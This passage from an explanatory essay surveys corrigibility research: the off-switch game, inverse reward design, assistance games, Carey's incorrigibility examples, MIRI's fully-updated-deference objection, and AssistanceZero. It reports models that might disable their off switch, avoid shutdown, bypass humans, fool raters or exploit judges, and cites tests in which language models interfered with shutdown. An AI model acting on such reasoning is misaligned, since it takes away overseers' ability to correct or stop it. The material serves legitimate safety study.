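| 95% | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 8.89 |

The robot should defer to the imperfect human when its confidence is between about 18% and 94.7%. At 95%, acting is slightly better than deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. Because the car is fairly sure what to do and the child's judgement is poor, it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

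"The Off-Switch Game" assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The human allows an action worth u with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−u/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. A human who wrongly blocks an action worth 10 one time in ten would wrongly allow an action worth −20 only one time in 82. If the robot is 95% confident that its action is worth 10 rather than −20, deferring to this human is worth about 8.54 and acting is worth 8.5. A small change in the robot's model of the human can reverse a choice this close.

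If the robot's beliefs about u follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the better alternative is

σ² × S − |μ| × C

S is the average rate at which the human's chance of allowing the action rises with the action's value. C is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the human's judgement, which is larger when the robot knows less. The second is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 follow-up, drops the assumptions about the shape of the robot's beliefs and of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

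Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty about its goal matches the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthens its incentive to defer, but also makes it worse at choosing an action to propose, and this loss grows with the number of actions available.

### A written reward as evidence

The off-switch game needs a human who is watching, but inverse reward design is for a robot that has only the reward function its designer wrote. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't expect lava, so she leaves it out of the reward function. A robot that takes this function literally gives lava whatever value the formula happens to produce, and may drive through it.

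Their robot instead treats the reward function as evidence about what Alice wants. It assumes that she picked a function that leads to good behaviour in the places she had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(βV)

V is the average true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in those places, and β here measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. A true reward that heavily penalises lava produces the same V as one that ignores it, because Alice's training map contains no lava. The robot can therefore learn a lot about grass from the written reward, but nothing about lava. The CoinRun agent's training was ambiguous in the same way, but this robot represents the ambiguity in the probabilities it gives to possible true rewards.

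Representing uncertainty about the goal does not by itself make a robot cautious. Suppose a route across lava saves 4 points of travel, and the robot thinks the lava is equally likely to be worth 20 or −20. The lava's expected value is 0, so a robot that maximises expected value will cross it. More generally, if such a robot cannot learn anything more before it acts, it behaves exactly as if the average of its possible reward functions were its true reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst of several plausible reward functions. In the worst case here, crossing scores 16 points less than going round, so the robot takes the detour. The robot in the off-switch game does not need to plan for the worst case, because it can get the missing information by waiting.

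The experiments used small grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. In the simplest test, the robot had a separate label for lava and reliably avoided it. In another test, two sensors had always agreed in training, but lava looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. The robot that took its stated goal literally drove onto the lava, while the cautious one went to a target that both sensors recognised.

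In a harder version, the robot received 50 measurements for each square and no label for lava. It still avoided the lava when Alice based her reward directly on the measurements. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target and Alice based her reward on its output. The literal robot was then quite likely to encounter lava that the classifier had labelled as target. The cautious robot had to find a reward that fitted behaviour based on those labels and estimate how uncertain that reward was. This was harder because the classifier's labels are not a simple weighted sum of the measurements.

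Planning for the worst also makes the robot avoid good surprises, so it would steer around an unexpected pot of gold as carefully as around lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that it will be better to use the robot's uncertainty to prompt questions to the designer about the new terrain. In a follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer provides more evidence in advance by writing a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method combines them into one. These rewards still provide no information about lava unless one of the environments contains some.

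### Assistance games

The off-switch game is a simple assistance game, in which a human and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. The machine starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates these probabilities as it watches the human. Inverse reward design is also an assistance game if the human's only action is writing the reward function.

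When a human and a robot share a reward, the human has a reason to teach the robot the goal. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster way to solve assistance games, which it calls by their older name. In the solutions, the human chose actions partly to reveal the goal, and the robot took this into account when interpreting them.

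What a person's action reveals about their goal depends on what they would have done with a different goal. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a person and a robot build one of two shapes out of blocks, and only the person knows which. Suppose the person's first block fits both shapes. If someone who wanted the first shape would have started with a block that fits only that shape, the ambiguous block is evidence for the second. If people choose their first block without thinking about the robot, the ambiguous block isn't evidence for either shape.

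An assistance game also removes a weakness of training on human ratings. A rater who is fooled by bad work rewards it, so training can teach a model to fool raters. In an assistance game, the machine's reward depends on whether it achieved the human's actual goal, so deceiving the human about the result does not increase the reward.

### A machine with the wrong possibilities in mind

These incentives depend on the machine having the right set of possible goals. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructed games in which a programmer's mistake removes these incentives. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human and a safe one is worth 1. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, the machine's code has the wrong sign and calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ.

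The faulty machine is still uncertain about θ, but it calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so nothing it could learn about θ would change its choice. When θ is 1, the human loses 50. This happens in 5% of games and lowers the average result by 2.5, while the other 95% can add at most 1.9. An off switch that the machine can ignore does not help, because the machine calculates that continuing is better.

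Forcing the machine to obey the switch helps, because the human can then request the safe action and order a shutdown if the machine takes the risky one, which gives an average result of 0.9. But the problem returns if the machine can avoid the situations in which the switch works and gains even slightly by doing so. A large reward for shutting down makes even a correctly programmed machine shut down instead of working.

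Carey accepts that the off-switch theorem holds when the machine's beliefs are correct. He objects that people most need an off switch when something else has gone wrong, and that no machine can practically keep track of every possibility that might matter. He recommends a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can check thoroughly, and a slight incentive for the machine to keep it.

Milli and colleagues had proposed a different safeguard, in which the machine obeys for a trial period and continues to obey if it predicts the human's orders badly. Carey gives a counterexample in which the machine cannot tell a good action from a bad one. Because the two look the same to the machine, the human appears to order the same action every time. The machine predicts these orders perfectly, so it no longer has to obey after the trial, and it then performs the bad action.

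A wrong model of the human can also remove the incentive to defer. Suppose the robot in the off-switch game is 90% sure that u is 10, and acting is worth 7. If it thinks the human errs 40% of the time, it values deferring at 4.6, so it acts. If the human actually errs only 1% of the time, deferring is really worth about 8.9.

Watching people more closely may not correct such a mistake. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that behaviour alone cannot reveal both what people want and how rational they are. Someone who switches off a helpful robot may have made a mistake, or may care about something the robot has overlooked. To tell these apart, designers have to build in an assumption about human rationality. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models the human's tastes and errors together as unknown to the robot, but this still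 requires assuming what form the errors take.

### When there is nothing left to learn

Another objection is that the machine will not stay uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a long dispute between CHAI (Russell's research centre at Berkeley) and MIRI (the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation). MIRI makes its case in the article *Problem of fully updated deference*.

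The argument assumes a machine that lets people switch it off because they know something about its goal that it doesn't. But the machine would do better to stay on, learn what they know by observing them, and then pursue the goal itself. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer to them. If it foresees this, it also has a reason to avoid shutdown now, so that it can act on what it will learn later.

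Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted this limit in the off-switch paper. Deferring to the human who errs one time in ten was worth 4.6 points, but the robot would get 6 if it could disable its switch and learn u some other way before deciding. Even with a perfect human, the benefit of deferring shrinks as the robot learns. At 99.9% confidence, deferring is better than acting by only 0.02 points, so even a slight delay would outweigh the benefit.

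Making the machine believe that it can't learn its goal by watching people would leave it no reason to let them switch it off, because it would believe that the attempt carried no information about the goal either. If some uncertainty can never be resolved, the machine will eventually act on the average of the remaining possibilities, as the robot did when it crossed the lava. It would also resist changes to its initial set of goals, for the same reason that a machine with a fixed goal resists changes to that goal.

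*Problem of fully updated deference* largely accepts the objection that a machine which has correctly learned what people want no longer needs to defer to them. If designers knew how to write a starting set of goals from which learning would reliably lead to the right one, they could let the machine learn and then trust it. The article argues that nobody knows how to write such a set. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is uncertain only about the colour. It might ask people which colour they prefer, but no answer would lead it to abandon its plan to make paperclips.

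Like Carey's, this objection therefore depends on the machine starting with the wrong possibilities. It matters most for a machine that can learn nearly everything people could tell it and can foresee doing so. A less capable machine may remain uncertain for as long as it is in use, and that uncertainty would give people some protection.

### When each side knows something the other does not

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files and knows which version of the operating system the computer runs. An assistant has code for the job and knows whether it is legacy or modern code. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

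| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always defers, the person must decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the person refuses. On version 2.0, running it is worth 2, so the person agrees. The average payoff over all four cases is 1.

The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and defers only when the code is modern. The human still agrees only on version 2.0, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4, or 1.75. Even with a perfectly rational human and a shared goal, the assistant does best by bypassing the human half the time.

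Giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant should always defer when the person can see only the first digit of the version number, and the average payoff is 1. When the person can see the whole number, the assistant should run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises to 4/3. The assistant now asks only about the other type, so the person knows which type it is and can make better decisions about it. Giving the assistant less information can also make it defer less.

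Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can report everything it has observed, there is a best strategy in which it always defers. If it can report only part of what it has observed, such a strategy is not guaranteed, and allowing one extra message can make the assistant defer less. But an agent that has misunderstood the situation, like the one at PocketOS, cannot give a reliable report.

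In these games, the machine helps the human by bypassing them, because the two have the same payoffs. The danger is that a machine with slightly wrong payoffs would have the same justification for acting alone, and the human would have trouble noticing.

### Building houses in Minecraft

All the games so far are tiny, and for years researchers could solve assistance games only when there were a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tried one with more than 10^400 possible goals. A human and an assistant build a house in a version of the block-building game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 spaces. Only the human sees the blueprint. Both players gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 for each wrong one.

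If the assistant is right about a block with probability p, the expected reward for placing it is 2p − 1, so it should place the block only when p is above 50%. An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, learned to build almost nothing before it had learned to predict the house, because an untrained assistant's blocks are mostly wrong. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant might learn to stop the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

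AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. Like the Go program KataGo, it combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The network also predicts which type of block belongs in each space and what the human will do next, and the search uses these predictions to plan.

Training the assistant required a simulated human. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses a total of 18 times and tried several ways of imitating them. Simulated humans that only maximised reward had built at least 96% of the house after five minutes, compared with 42% for real people. Assistants trained with these simulated humans performed worst, which is practical evidence for the worry about wrong models of the human. The best simulated humans combined imitation with some planning and worked at about the same speed as real people.

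The researchers then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants based on common ways of training language models. One predicted what the human would do next, like a tool that completes code. The other learned to imitate an expert human assistant. With a simulated human on new houses, the results were:

| Assistant | Human's building actions | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
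| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human | 240 | 2% |
| Imitates an expert | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Sixteen people also built a house alone and with three assistants, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. It also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

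This is good evidence that uncertainty about a goal can make an assistant more useful in a fairly complex task, but much weaker evidence about safety. The assistant had no off switch to disable, and every goal was a house from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant's set of possible goals was correct by design. Carey and MIRI doubt that designers could arrange this for human values in general. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare their assistant with one trained on human ratings, because the usual method for such training is hard to apply to single moves in a shared game.

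### Language models that weigh whether to ask

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how the same training could work for language models. One model would play a user with a hidden task, such as writing a program that passes certain tests, and another would judge whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would have to find out what the user wanted over several messages, so training would reward good questions. It would not reward fooling the simulated user, because the judge would check the work against the real task. But the judge is another proxy, and the assistant could learn to exploit its mistakes, as happens with reward models.

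*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) treats a conversation as an assistance game. The reward is the value of the final result minus a penalty for the conversation, so the agent should ask a question only if the expected improvement in the result is greater than the penalty for asking.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related rule, which is to ask when the expected information gain exceeds the cost. The two rules can lead to different decisions. Suppose a user is equally likely to want either of two reports, the right one is worth 10 and the wrong one nothing, and asking has a cost of 1. Guessing is worth 5 on average, and asking is worth 9. If the agent could write a combined report worth 9.5 whichever report the user wanted, it should not ask, even though the answer would still provide one bit of information.

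A simpler approach relies on prompting. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent rates how much the request leaves open, from 0 to 1, before every action. A rating of 0.5 means that the user probably has an unstated preference and the agent would be guessing. If the rating is above a set threshold, the agent must ask the user for clarification. This is easy to add to an existing model, but it works only if the model detects what is missing, which was difficult for the models in *Ambig-SWE*.

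These methods determine when an agent should ask about a task, but not whether it will let people stop it. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites tests in which some language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. *The Oversight Game* (2025) includes the off-switch game as a special case but does not rely on uncertainty about the goal. At each step the agent either acts or asks for oversight, and it learns from its rewards when to ask. This deference doesn't have to fade as the agent becomes more certain of its goal. But it is a learned habit, so it might fail in situations unlike those in training, as the CoinRun agent's habit of running right did.
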